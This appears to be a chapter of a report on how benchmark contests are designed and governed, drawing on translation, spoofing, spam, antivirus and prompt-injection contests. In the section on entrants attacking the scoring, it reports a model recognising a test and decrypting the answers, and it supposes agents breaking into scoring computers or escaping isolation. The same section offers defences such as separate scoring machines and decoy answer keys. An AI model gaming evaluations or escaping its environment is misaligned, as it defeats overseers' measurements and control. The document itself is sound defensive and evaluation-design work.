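| T27 | 21 | 26.17% | 3 | 3.42% |
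| T06 | 24 | 28.41% | 7 | 5.02% |

T47 seems to have entered nearly the same system in both conditions, and it dropped from second place to 26th because its rivals could now use outside data. T27 rose from 21st to third. Teams may have put more work into one condition than the other, but the changes are large enough to suggest that learning from limited data and making good use of a pre-trained model are different skills, and that a contest with one condition would have tested only one of them.

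WMT also has two tracks, but its limits are different. WMT (2025) stopped restricting entrants to particular training data. Instead, entrants to the "constrained" track had to use publicly licensed data and models, keep their final system under 20 billion parameters, and publish its weights. The unconstrained track had no limits. Constrained systems compete only against each other, while unconstrained systems compete against everyone.

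The size limit applies only to the final model, so a team may use a much larger model to train a small one. The 2026 rules add that a team combining several models must count their combined size towards the limit. They also require teams to release their weights "together with system submission", but WMT's calendar puts the release in August with the papers, at least a month after the translations were due. An entrant could reasonably follow either, so an organiser should state each deadline only once.

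Publishing the weights allowed the organisers to recommend the 2025 constrained systems as starting points for 2026. They also added a tutorial on adapting Hunyuan, the best of those systems.

"Constrained" has a third meaning in WMT's model compression task, where entrants shrink a language model while trying to preserve its translation quality. Everyone in the constrained track starts from the same model, Gemma 3 12B (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*). The WMT call for participation also limits them to a common pool of tuning data.

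| Track | What the rules fix | What a win can show |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, closed | Training data | A better way of learning from those data |
| ASVspoof 5, open | No overlap with the evaluation data | What detectors can now achieve, but not whether the method or the extra data made the difference |
| WMT general task, constrained | Size of the final model; public weights | The best system that other researchers can run and build on |
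| WMT general task, unconstrained | Nothing | The best translations, for whatever reason |
| WMT compression task, constrained | Starting model and tuning data | A better way of compressing that model |

Safety comparisons of commercial models resemble the open and unconstrained tracks, because each developer chooses its own training data and outsiders rarely know what data it used. Such a comparison can show which model is hardest to attack but not why. An organiser who wants to know which defence against prompt injection works best could copy the compression task by giving every team the same open model and the same example attacks. The winning defence might still work less well on other models.

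### Outputs, programs and services

The simplest entry is a file of outputs. WMT entrants download the source texts and return their translations. In 2025 they had to run a script that checked whether they had translated every document in their chosen languages, kept the paragraph breaks and included the test suites. The organisers don't have to run anyone's software, but they can't see how a team produced its file. The main test had only a few hundred passages per source language and entrants had two weeks, so a team could have paid people to correct the worst mistakes.

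If entrants submit programs, the organiser knows that a machine did the work. The spam track needed programs anyway, to keep mail private. According to Cormack, each filter in 2006 had to accept five commands: start up, classify a message, learn that a message was legitimate, learn that it was spam, and shut down. It could not use the network and was limited to 1 GB of memory, 1 GB of temporary disk space and an average of two seconds per message, plus a minute to start.

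Even with a limit of two seconds per message, the organisers could have needed up to 102 days of computer time, not counting the active learning task. The two private collections had 61,143 messages, and each filter processed them once with immediate feedback and once with delayed feedback. At two seconds per message, that would take 68 hours per filter, and nine groups could submit four filters each.

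The network ban stopped filters from sending private mail to their developers or to an outside service for classification. It also ruled out live blocklists, which real filters use. Organisers of a contest for AI agents face a harder version of this choice, because many agents can do little without a network.

Organisers need to run the entries themselves when speed or memory counts towards the result, because teams' own measurements would depend on their hardware. Gowda and colleagues therefore had entrants in the compression task submit complete, runnable systems.

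Organisers can often access commercial models only through a service. Kocmi and colleagues used one script to collect translations from all the language models they added in 2025. The script requested a whole document at once and fell back to smaller pieces if the model lost the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of documents whole, while Llama 3.1 8B translated 27.1%. Kocmi and colleagues warn that a generic script may disadvantage models tuned for particular translation instructions.

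The settings also differed. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for Qwen3 235B, because it might have caused errors in collecting the translations, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini produced 16.4 million tokens and cost about $251, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for GPT-4.1. Human judges rated Gemini highest, and some of its lead may have come from the extra computation. An organiser who tests a service in effect configures the entry, and should publish the settings and the cost with the score. Providers could also propose settings before the test, as long as their customers get the same ones.

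### Descriptions, anonymity and penalties

Other researchers can make little use of a score if they don't know what produced it. A description of the method also gives the organiser some chance of noticing that a team broke the training rules. Without the rule that entrants explain their methods, MLSEC's organisers would not have discovered that their file check had failed.

Many teams don't submit a required system description if they can avoid it. In ASVspoof 2021, 72 teams registered, 54 submitted valid scores and only 34 supplied the description that the rules required. The others stayed in the ranking without a team identifier. This was a weak penalty, since the series promises entrants anonymity and the identifiers were only codes such as T23. ASVspoof 5 had the same penalty, and 26 of the 65 entries in its stand-alone detection task appear without an identifier. The top five teams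 in each condition supplied descriptions, but the teams in sixth and seventh place in the closed condition did not.

Anonymity probably persuades some companies to enter, because a poor result won't embarrass them in public. The organiser can keep names confidential and still require each team to describe its training data and method before ranking it.

WMT set a harsher penalty. In 2025, teams had a week after the deadline to choose their main system, name its track and submit an abstract. If they didn't, WMT left their systems out of the human evaluation. Even so, Kocmi and colleagues list three systems for which they had no information or paper. In 2026 the organisers replaced the abstract with a questionnaire about the model and made it a condition of entry, though they still required a paper later. A questionnaire is easier to enforce because teams can complete it before they know their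 results, when they still have a reason to cooperate.

Of the 43 teams that registered for WMT's 2025 general task, seven withdrew or were disqualified. Kocmi and colleagues give a single figure for both. Organisers should count disqualifications separately and give the reason for each, anonymously if necessary, so that future entrants know how strictly the organisers apply the rules.

The penalty should also fit the offence. A team that trained on forbidden recordings by mistake could move to the open track, where its result is still informative, but one that tampered with the scoring should be disqualified. The organiser should let either team reply before announcing anything, because an accusation of cheating is hard to take back.

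### Products altered for the test

Some entrants follow every rule about data and format but submit something that their customers will never use. Antivirus testers dealt with two such cases in spring 2015.

Three testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin, found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had given them a product with different settings from the version ordinary users got. The labs' copies had a detection engine licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off, while users got the opposite. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) quotes the labs' view that the users' settings would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. The labs withdrew all the certifications they had awarded the company that year.

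The labs had received the software directly from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports that they got confirmation of the different settings only after several requests. Downloading the product themselves might not have helped, because the labs also found the altered version on "ostensibly public" parts of the company's websites, according to their statement quoted in Cluley's *Revealed*.

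South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied supplying the labs with a different version and stopped taking part in their tests. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports a statement that is hard to reconcile with this denial, in which the company said that all Chinese antivirus firms adjusted their software for Western labs because Westerners behave differently online.

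Qihoo also accused two rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of gaming the tests. The labs investigated and, within days, acted against Tencent too. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) explains that Tencent's product skipped the applications and files that AV-Test used to measure speed, which made it look faster. Malware hidden in one of those files could have escaped detection. The list of skipped files seemed to change whenever the testers changed their applications. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin thought Tencent learned about the changes from data its software sent back.

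All recent public versions of Tencent's product gave test files special treatment, so a rule that vendors must submit the public version would have caught Qihoo but not Tencent. To catch cheating like Tencent's, a tester needs similar items that are not in the test. If a product scans ten popular applications in the test very quickly but takes far longer to scan ten equally popular ones that are not in it, the vendor has probably singled out the test items.

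AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) later set out how the industry expects testers and vendors to behave. Testers also try to use products as customers do. For example, under AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, the lab installs the latest version and normally keeps the default settings.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies often quote. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few providers could privately test several variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. At the extreme, one provider tested 27 private variants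 before a release.

As with repeated submissions, the best of many scores is partly luck. If 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts each score by about 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ, the provider can also release the one that Arena voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

The operators disputed several of the findings. They said they publish a score only for the model that a provider releases, so that the provider can't just report its best test result. According to The Decoder, they try to meet every provider's request for testing as far as their capacity allows, and they deny that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also rejects a claim that testing before release can raise a score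 by more than 100 points, because the numbers behind it did not come from Chatbot Arena. It puts the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the lower figure left out models with public weights such as Llama and Gemma.

The corrections to the numbers affect how large the problem is, but the main objection still applies. Willison points out that a company can still submit dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the others' scores unpublished. If the published score comes only from votes cast after the release, it will exclude the 20 points of luck in the example, but the company will still benefit from having picked the variant that suits the voters, and readers will not know how many variants it tried.

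Qihoo gave its customers a different product from the one the labs tested, while an Arena provider may well release the exact model that earned the published score. Requiring the tested system to be the released one therefore does not address private variants. To address them, the organiser has to register every variant before scoring it and publish at least the number each provider tried, and preferably all the scores. Banning private tests would be a mistake in a safety contest, because they let developers find and fix weaknesses before the public is exposed to them.

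### Checking that the tested system is the released one

For software or a model with public weights, the organiser can check that the released files match the tested ones by comparing their digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprints don't cover settings stored elsewhere, which were the whole problem in the Qihoo case, so the organiser must also record the settings used in the test and compare them with those on an ordinary user's computer.

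If a model runs only on its provider's servers, the organiser has no files to compare. The best substitute is to buy access through an ordinary account, without mentioning the contest, and repeat part of the test. If the model refused 95% of harmful requests in the official test but the public version refuses only 85%, with 200 requests in each run, the difference is more than three times what chance would typically produce. A difference of three points could easily be luck, so the organiser should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

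The rule also has to define "released", because a provider may offer the same model with different filters, system instructions (the company's standing instructions to the model) or amounts of reasoning. The simplest definition is the version and settings that a new customer gets by default on a stated date. A provider that wants a result for its most secure configuration can enter it separately under a name that makes the difference clear.

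Safety tests often take place before a model is released, when there is no public version to compare with the one tested. The organiser can label the result provisional, repeat a sample of the test after the release, and withdraw the result if the scores don't match or the model is never released. The provider needs to agree to this before the test, and the organiser should be able to enforce the agreement even if the provider is also paying for the contest.

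### Entrants that attack the scoring

The spam track relied heavily on trust. In the 2006 active learning task, the rules let a filter request the correct answers for a limited number of messages. But entrants were free to modify the program that supplied those answers, and it had access to the complete answer key. The five research groups that took part had no prize money at stake and little reason to cheat, and there is no sign that any of them did.

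Competitions for AI agents need much stronger protection. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers. An agent with hacking skills could break into the computer that does the scoring. If it also escaped its isolated test environment, it could harm people outside the contest.

A rule against such behaviour is still necessary, but an organiser can't rely on an agent to obey it, and the people who enter the agent may not expect it to break the rules. The rules should make entrants responsible for everything their agents do, list the systems that agents may access and forbid access to any others. Every contest needs these rules, because human entrants may use agents without saying so.

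The contest's computers should be set up so that breaking the rules gains an agent as little as possible:

- Keep the answer key, the scoring program and any passwords for them on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. Collect the agent's outputs and score them after it has stopped running.
- Block the network by default. If the task needs web pages, supply saved copies. A list of permitted websites is weaker protection, because an agent may find the answers on one of them or use it to exchange messages with other agents.
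- Plant a false answer key somewhere the agent has no business looking. An entry that reproduces its mistakes has almost certainly used it.
- Keep a record of the agent's actions on a computer it can't alter, and have someone on duty with the authority to stop the run.

Organisers should also explain the scoring method in advance. If agents look for information about scoring, publishing the method removes one reason for them to break in. Publishing also makes the metric easier to game, but entrants need to know the metric for the contest to be fair. The test items and their answers can remain secret.

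If an agent attacks the scoring in a contest, the organiser can simply disqualify the entry. In a safety evaluation, however, the attack may be the most important finding about the model, and deleting the entry from the results would hide it. The evaluator should withhold the score, since it no longer measures the intended skill, and publish an account of what the agent did.

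## Publishing results and comparing rounds

After a round, the organiser has to decide how much of the test to publish. Other researchers need the test items, the answers and the entrants' outputs to check a result or build on it. But once the items are public, developers can train on them, and a later score on the same items means less. Publishing attack data is also risky, because a text that hijacked an agent in a contest may also hijack the same agent in real use.

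### What organisers release

| Contest | What anyone can get | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|
| WMT general task | Source texts, reference translations, entrants' translations and human judgements | – |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Recordings and, after the contest, labels and metadata | Names of the teams |
| TREC Spam Track | Public mail, for research only; detailed results for each filter | Private mail |
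| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | Software for running the scenarios; 95 attacks | Partner laboratories get the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models; UK and US government institutes get everything |

WMT and ASVspoof can release their test data, along with the human judgements or labels, because they collect new material for each round. They also benefit from doing so. The program that now picks difficult texts for WMT was trained on human judgements from earlier rounds, and public labels allowed outsiders to discover that silences in ASVspoof's 2019 recordings helped distinguish fake speech from real speech.

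Published data also let researchers try methods that the contest excluded. Liu and colleagues list four later detectors with results on both the deepfake and telephone tasks of 2021. All four beat the contest's winner on deepfakes, but only one did so on telephone speech. Published data may also go largely unused. Liu and colleagues found hardly any later work on the 2021 replay recordings.

The spam track's organisers had to protect the people whose mail they used. Cormack describes a choice between public mail, which anyone can reuse to compare filters, and private mail, which is more realistic but hard to access. Cormack and Lynam let researchers use the public 2007 collection if they accepted a usage agreement, but did not let them republish any substantial part of it.

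Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious with the Arena's attacks. The 95 they published had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. This selection protects users of commercial products, but not people who run Qwen themselves. To prevent misuse, they described the most reusable attack templates only in outline.

The published attacks are also a poor test of strong models, since the organisers chose them partly because strong models resisted them. Researchers who want a harder test can ask for an evaluation on the full set of 2,679 saved attacks. They get a score without seeing the attacks, as with the spam track's escrowed mail.

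An organiser could also delay publishing attacks until the affected companies have had time to fix their products. It is best to set the publication date before the contest, because a company with an unfixed weakness will always have a reason to ask for more time.

### When developers train on the attacks

AI companies can legitimately train on the Arena's attacks to make their models safer, but a lower attack success rate is then hard to interpret.

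For its Beam report, for example, Reflection AI adapted two public benchmarks of indirect prompt injection and used the same attack throughout, a message in which the attacker pretends to be the user. DeepSeek V4 Flash did what the attacker wanted in 17.9% of cases on one benchmark and 10.0% on the other. The newer V4.1 Flash did so in none of the 949 cases on the first or the 560 on the second. It may have become better at ignoring hostile instructions in general, or its developer may have trained it on messages much like this one, and the results fit both explanations.

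Reflection AI warns that a score of zero means only that this attack failed in these tests. Beam itself obeyed the message in 3.1% and 3.6% of cases. Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few individual attempts at cyber attacks, persuasion, general harmful content and prompt injection worked, but in most of those scenarios at least one did. The scenarios differed from those in the benchmarks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a low rate on one fixed message leaves many other attacks untested.

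An organiser can learn more by withholding a random half of the successful attacks from developers. Suppose both halves worked 60% of the time on a company's old model. If the released attacks work 10% of the time on the new model and the withheld ones work 45% of the time, most of the improvement is confined to attacks the company received. If both halves work 10% of the time, the improvement is more general, at least across the methods attackers used in that round.

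However, a company may already have the withheld half, because attacks on a commercial model pass through its provider's servers. Attacks on competitors' closed models are therefore a better control, and the Arena's organisers don't give those to rival companies. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 would be a good control for other developers' models, because they transferred best to other models in the reruns, but there were too few to detect a small difference.

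Unequal access to attack data also makes the next ranking harder to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the first round's scenarios, but Dziemian and colleagues also tested models from Google, xAI and several Chinese companies. If only partners receive attacks on their own models, a partner's model may move up in the next round because its developer had better training data. Organisers should publish who received which attacks and when, and ask developers whether they trained on those attacks.

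Evaluators can also use the attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on techniques from the Arena, so Shade can produce new attacks once developers have dealt with the old ones. However, Gray Swan trained the prompt injection version against Claude models, and Reflection AI advises caution when using that test to compare different companies' models.

### Why a lower error rate may not mean progress

Even if nobody trains on old items, scores from two rounds can differ because the test changed. In 2007, TREC's blog track, in which entrants searched for opinions in blog posts, used the same 3.2 million posts as in 2006, with 50 new search topics written by the same method. The median precision score rose from 0.1059 to 0.2416. *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (Voorhees and Buckland, 2008) says it was unclear without further investigation whether the systems had improved or the topics were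 easier.

The spam track's results are just as hard to interpret. The table shows the area above the ROC curve (lower is better) on each year's public English mail, for the best filter overall and the best from the Jozef Stefan Institute, which entered every year. The 2005 figures come from Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*.

| Year | Best filter | Best filter from the Jozef Stefan Institute |
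|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2006 | 0.0540% | 0.0605% |
| 2007 | 0.0055% | 0.0297% |

The best filters' results were more than twice as bad in 2006 as in 2005, then ten times better in 2007. The Jozef Stefan Institute's results moved in the same directions, which suggests that much of the change came from the mail rather than the filters. The organisers built each year's collection differently, using Enron's mail in 2005, messages from the web in 2006 and everything that reached one server in 2007.

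The gap between the columns is more informative. In 2006 the best filter's error was only slightly lower than the institute's, but in 2007 it was less than a fifth as high. Other teams had therefore pulled ahead of the institute, regardless of how hard the mail was to filter. This is still rough evidence, because the institute may have changed its filters from year to year.

Scores from the Arena's later rounds will be at least as hard to compare. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan designs the scenarios to be as hard as the real tasks that leading models can do today, so the scenarios should get harder as models improve. After the first round, Dziemian and colleagues also planned to take more scenarios from real transcripts, balance the three types of agent, and test models with and without extended reasoning.

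Each of these changes could move the success rate on its own. In the first round, tool-calling agents were the easiest to attack and coding agents the hardest. At that round's rates, the overall rate would be 3.8% if tool-calling agents received half of all attempts and the other two types a quarter each. If coding agents received half instead, it would be 3.2% with the same models. When the researchers reran the saved attacks, Kimi K2 followed fewer of them with extended reasoning (30%) than without it (35%).

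### Separating better systems from easier tests

An anchor set lets an organiser change the systems and the test one at a time. Suppose last year's best injection filter missed 20% of last year's attacks, and this year's best filter misses 10% of this year's. The organiser runs both filters on both sets.

| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's filter | 20% missed | 14% missed |
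| This year's filter | 15% missed | 10% missed |

The new filter is better on both sets, by five points on the old attacks and four on the new ones. The other five or six points of the ten-point fall come from the new attacks being easier. An organiser who published only the 20% and the 10% would have made the filter's improvement look about twice as large as it was.

The same table can reveal training on published items. If this year's filter missed only 5% of last year's attacks but 14% of this year's, it would be no better than the old filter on new attacks, and its developers probably trained on the old ones. As with batches of secret prompts, the sets need to be large, because with only 100 attacks in each, a difference of four points could easily be luck.

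#### The same person's mail

In the spam track, the mail of one person, known as X, provided a rough basis for comparing rounds. The 2005 collection, MrX, contained X's mail from 2003 and 2004, and the 2006 collection, MrX2, drew on mail from October 2005 to April 2006. By then X was receiving about 50% more spam but roughly the same amount of legitimate mail, so the organisers removed messages at random, mostly spam, until the new collection matched the old one in size and share of spam. MrX2 contained 9,039 legitimate messages and 40,135 spam messages.

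This matching rules out some explanations for a change in scores, because the user is the same and a filter that learns from each message gets the same number of examples. But the messages are new, so a lower error could still mean that X's newer spam was easier to recognise.

The organisers could have compared the two years by running the 2006 filters on the 2005 mail, since they had both the programs and the escrowed messages. Cormack judged the new mail no harder, but noted in the *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* that a detailed comparison with 2005 had not yet been made.

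The organisers did not match the next collection, MrX3, to the previous one. They included all of X's mail this time, which raised the share of spam from 82% to 95% and made the collection more than three times as large, so filters had far more messages to learn from. These changes make it hard to tell how much better the filters themselves had become when the best error on X's mail fell from 0.0363% in 2006 to 0.0042% in 2007. The Jozef Stefan Institute's best error on X's mail also fell, from 0.0809% to 0.0229%.

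#### The old task inside the new one

ASVspoof's organisers included a baseline for comparison with the 2019 round in the 2021 telephone task. One of the task's seven conditions, C1, repeated the 2019 task without sending the audio over a telephone line. It used the same speakers and 13 attack methods but added many new recordings, so a detector could not do well just by fitting the old ones.

Comparing C1 with the other conditions shows how telephone transmission affected detection. For one voice-conversion attack, the ten best detectors had a median t-DCF of about 0.4 in C1 and over 0.8 when the speech passed through an ordinary telephone network. Without C1, the organisers could not have told whether telephone transmission made this attack harder to detect or the 2021 detectors were bad at detecting it anyway.

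Comparing C1 with the 2019 results is harder. The organisers had changed the t-DCF, and under the new version the speaker verification system's errors gave even a perfect detector a score above zero. Comparing the two rounds therefore requires using the equal error rate or rescoring one of them. Entrants could also have gained an advantage by training on the 2019 evaluation set, which had the same speakers and attacks. The rules forbade this, but the organisers had little means of checking.

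C1 also kept the long pauses in the genuine recordings, so a lower error in C1 could mean that detectors had become better at using silence. An anchor set keeps the old test's faults as well as its difficulty, so organisers should recheck it for artefacts each time they use it.

#### Old attacks and old models

In a contest with live attackers, saved attacks can serve as the old items. Dziemian and colleagues reran theirs on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the set includes some attacks only because they had already worked on it.

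This can't explain the whole gap. The researchers saved at most nine attacks for each model and scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked on it again, 36% of the others would have worked on it too, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore more resistant to these attacks, but the results don't show how it would do against people who had time to study it.

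Keeping an older model in each new round, with the same settings as before, lets the organiser check whether the attackers have changed. A model with public weights is convenient because no provider can change or withdraw it. But the open models in the first round were among the easier targets, so results against one may show whether the average attacker has improved but not whether the best attackers have. Where possible, the organiser should also keep one of the strongest models from the previous round.

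### When to stop

By 2007 the area above the ROC curve was about 0.01% or less for the best spam filters, but the detailed results are less reassuring. In the delayed feedback task, the best filter blocked 147 of 25,220 legitimate messages at its own threshold. According to TREC's results, if it had blocked only one legitimate message in 10,000, it would have let through about 4.9% of spam (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 41%).

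The filter's overall score of 0.0086% was also uncertain, with an interval from 0.0038% to 0.0195% that includes the scores of the next three filters. All the filters handled the same mail, so comparing them message by message might separate them better. If that doesn't produce a clear order either, another round of the same test is unlikely to help anyone choose between the leaders. The lack of a clear order is a better reason to stop or change a test than a low error rate, which may only reflect the choice of metric.

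The spam track ended after 2007. Voorhees and Buckland's volume announces that the spam and genomics tracks were closing and that similar tasks would probably appear elsewhere, but gives no reason. New methods were still overtaking old ones. Cormack notes in the same proceedings that text compression models did best in 2005, a filter that used pairs of words in 2006, and support vector machines and logistic regression in 2007. TREC itself continued, with four existing tracks and a new one on relevance feedback planned for 2008.

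MLSEC had moved on from malware by its last round, in 2022. Why its organisers held no more is unclear.

WMT's organisers have kept their series going by widening the task beyond news and making it harder. The contest remains useful to people who build translation systems, but a 2026 score measures performance on a different task from a 2021 score. A small anchor set of ordinary news, kept in every round, would show whether systems that handle the new task well have become worse at the old one.

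A test can also stop separating the best models but still identify weak ones. In Reflection AI's version of one injection benchmark, three of the 11 models obeyed the fixed attack in 0.1% of cases or fewer, but GPT-OSS-120B did so in 32.5% and Inkling 1T in 43.4%. An organiser could stop publishing a ranking for such a test but keep it as a minimum requirement, because a company choosing a model would still want to know whether it fails.

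If an organiser stops, others may want to continue. The CEAS conference did so in 2008, using the spam track's test software, which was free and ran on different systems.

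## Deciding who runs, pays for and oversees a contest

CEAS could take over the spam contest because the test software was free, but a series also needs people to judge entries, settle disputes and pay the bills. The people most willing to do this often have a stake in the results because they sell or have built one of the systems under test.

### Four arrangements

| Series | Who runs it | Who pays | Main conflict of interest |
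|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (2007) | NIST, with a programme committee and a coordinator for each track | NIST and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency | Coordinators can enter their own track |
| ASVspoof | Speech researchers, mostly at universities and public institutes | Research grants and the organisers' employers | Some organisers have worked for companies in the field |
| MLSEC (2021) | Security and technology companies | The same companies | Sponsors build the targets and promote their own tools |
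| WMT (2025) | Researchers from universities, institutes and companies | Partners, each sponsoring particular language pairs | Organisers' employers have systems in the ranking |

NIST was a neutral organiser for TREC because it had no search engine or spam filter to sell. It could also hire its own judges for many of the tasks, and most of them were retired intelligence analysts, according to Voorhees and Buckland. NIST chaired the 2007 programme committee, but industry also had a say, with six of the 14 members coming from companies and consultancies. Three others were from NIST, four from universities and one from Australia's national research agency. The proceedings also stated that mentioning a product implied neither endorsement nor criticism by NIST, which made it harder for a company to present a good score as government approval.

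The drawback was slow publication. The conference met in November 2007, but the printed proceedings are dated December 2008. An AI company can release and replace a model in less time.

Conflicts of interest can remain even with a neutral host. Gordon Cormack sat on the committee, coordinated the spam track, collected its mail and entered his own filters. Nothing suggests he misused this position, and other researchers could test filters on the public mail. But an organiser who knows the private mail could unintentionally tune a filter to it. The simplest remedy is to score organisers' entries but leave them out of the official ranking.

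ASVspoof has no comparable institution behind it. Researchers in France, Finland, Japan and elsewhere have organised it, largely on research grants. Most had no product to promote, though Héctor Delgado, who helped organise several rounds, worked during the 2021 round for Nuance, which sold voice verification. An academic consortium can reward people who contribute attacks with co-authorship at no cost, but it can't easily make them work to a deadline, because running the contest is nobody's main job.

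Company sponsors can move faster. MRG Effitas (2021), a security testing company, describes that year's MLSEC as a collaboration with Microsoft, CUJO AI, VMRay and Nvidia. CUJO AI built the phishing detectors solely for the contest, so the organisers didn't have to persuade a company to let strangers attack its product, but the results also revealed little about any product. The sponsors offered a bonus prize for the best attack that used Counterfit, Microsoft's free tool for testing machine-learning systems. A free tool helps beginners, but rewarding its use steers entrants towards the kinds of attack it supports.

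WMT's organisers in 2025 included staff from Google, Microsoft and Cohere, and the ranking included systems from Google and Cohere. Cohere had the most roles. It employed the first author of the findings, its model Command A was one of the automatic judges, and its employees scored the English-to-Italian translations, a category in which three Cohere systems were competing.

In a rough check of the published results, Cohere's employees don't seem to have favoured their own company. They placed its entry, CommandA-WMT, between fifth and seventh in Italian. The entry's best place in any language was fifth to sixth, in Czech, where Charles University supplied the annotators. Command A itself did best in Egyptian Arabic, where Toloka AI's annotators put it third. The automatic ranking, which used Command A as one of its judges, put CommandA-WMT second in Italian. That entry also used a selection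 method that usually relies on automatic metrics, which could explain the higher place.

Universities have conflicts of interest too. Charles University's annotators judged Czech translations while one of its own systems was competing. That system came 16th in English-to-Czech. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry in all 23 translation directions. Christof Monz, who co-wrote the paper, was a WMT organiser in 2025, when the university also entered a system.

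Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave WMT with few experts. Its main safeguards are dividing the annotation among partners, so that none supplies the annotators for every language, and publishing the translations and human scores, so that outsiders can recalculate the ranking. Partners could also swap languages so that no one judges a contest their employer has entered.

Sponsorship also affects which parts of a contest get resources. Kocmi and colleagues had human judges for only about half of the language pairs in 2025, and a language that no partner cares about is unlikely to get them. A safety contest that depends on sponsors may likewise neglect harms that no sponsor cares about.

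### Companies that help test their own models

The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena combined several of these arrangements. Nine of its report's 31 authors came from Gray Swan, five from the UK and US government institutes, and 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets. Zico Kolter, a senior author from Gray Swan, had joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Dziemian and colleagues state that Gray Swan ran the contest, built the benchmark and wrote the report. The UK institute and AI companies sponsored the contest. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios and advised on running its own model, SecAlign. The government institutes commented on the scoring and the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper.

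This cooperation brought in money and gave the organisers access they would otherwise have lacked, for example to commercial models without their usual filters. It also made fixes more likely, because the companies received the attacks on their own models.

The main risk is that a company knows what its model will face. Staff who help write a scenario about a coding agent may, without intending to cheat, pass ideas to colleagues who train the company's own coding agent. Sponsors can also keep an embarrassing subject out of the contest, and no later check of the scores would reveal that. Gray Swan sells testing services to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

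Several safeguards limit these risks. Hiding the models behind false names kept attackers from favouring a sponsor, and a program did much of the judging. Anyone can run the contest software, and the two government institutes have the complete data, so someone outside the companies can recheck the ranking.

Companies with more authors on the paper did not consistently get better results. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models came out best. But Meta had 11 authors, more than any other company with a model in the test, and its SecAlign was not among the most robust models. xAI had no authors, yet its Grok 4 came just behind the Claude models when the researchers reran saved attacks. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but a small advantage from knowing the scenarios would be hard to detect with only 13 models.

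The organiser could measure such an advantage by having people with no ties to the companies write half of the scenarios in secret. If a sponsor's model ranks clearly higher on the shared half than on the secret half, its developer probably benefited from the preview. Sponsors should also agree in writing before the contest opens that they can't block or delay the results.

### How much say vendors should have

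Antivirus companies have argued about this for much longer than AI companies. They do so through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testing labs. AMTSO describes its purpose as improving "business conditions" for developing, using, testing and rating antivirus products.

Under AMTSO's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2019), testers should treat every product equally, whether a vendor commissions the test for marketing or a magazine commissions it for an article. The principles also discourage creating new malware for tests because of the risk to the public, but allow that testers may have good reasons to modify existing malware. A red-teaming contest requires entrants to invent attacks, so it can't follow that second principle and needs stricter rules for handling what they invent.

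According to TechTarget, a lab that wants to comply with AMTSO's standard must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed test plan before testing starts, so that vendors can object to problems in the design. A vendor might notice, for example, that the lab plans to test its product without the internet connection it needs. But advance notice also gives a dishonest vendor time to prepare a special version of its product for the test.

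NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, thought vendors had too much power. In February 2017 one vendor, CrowdStrike, went to court to stop it from publishing test results. CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* (2018) reports that a judge refused to block publication. In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, alleging that the vendors were using AMTSO's nominally voluntary standard to boycott labs that didn't follow it. It also objected to software licences that forbade customers to test a product without the vendor's permission.

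AMTSO had about three times as many vendors as testers among its members. According to the National Law Review, AMTSO replied that the imbalance reflected the market, that anyone could join, and that adopting a voluntary standard and debating its merits was legal. The US Justice Department asked the court not to dismiss the case yet, because it wanted more evidence on whether AMTSO deserved the protection that US law gives to standards organisations.

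The court nevertheless dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019. TechTarget explains that NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, or that AMTSO and ESET had taken part in it. The judge allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint, but it dropped the case that December, so the court never decided whether vendors had too much influence over the standard. NSS Labs was also a flawed advocate for independent testing, because in a settlement with CrowdStrike it had retracted its results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised.

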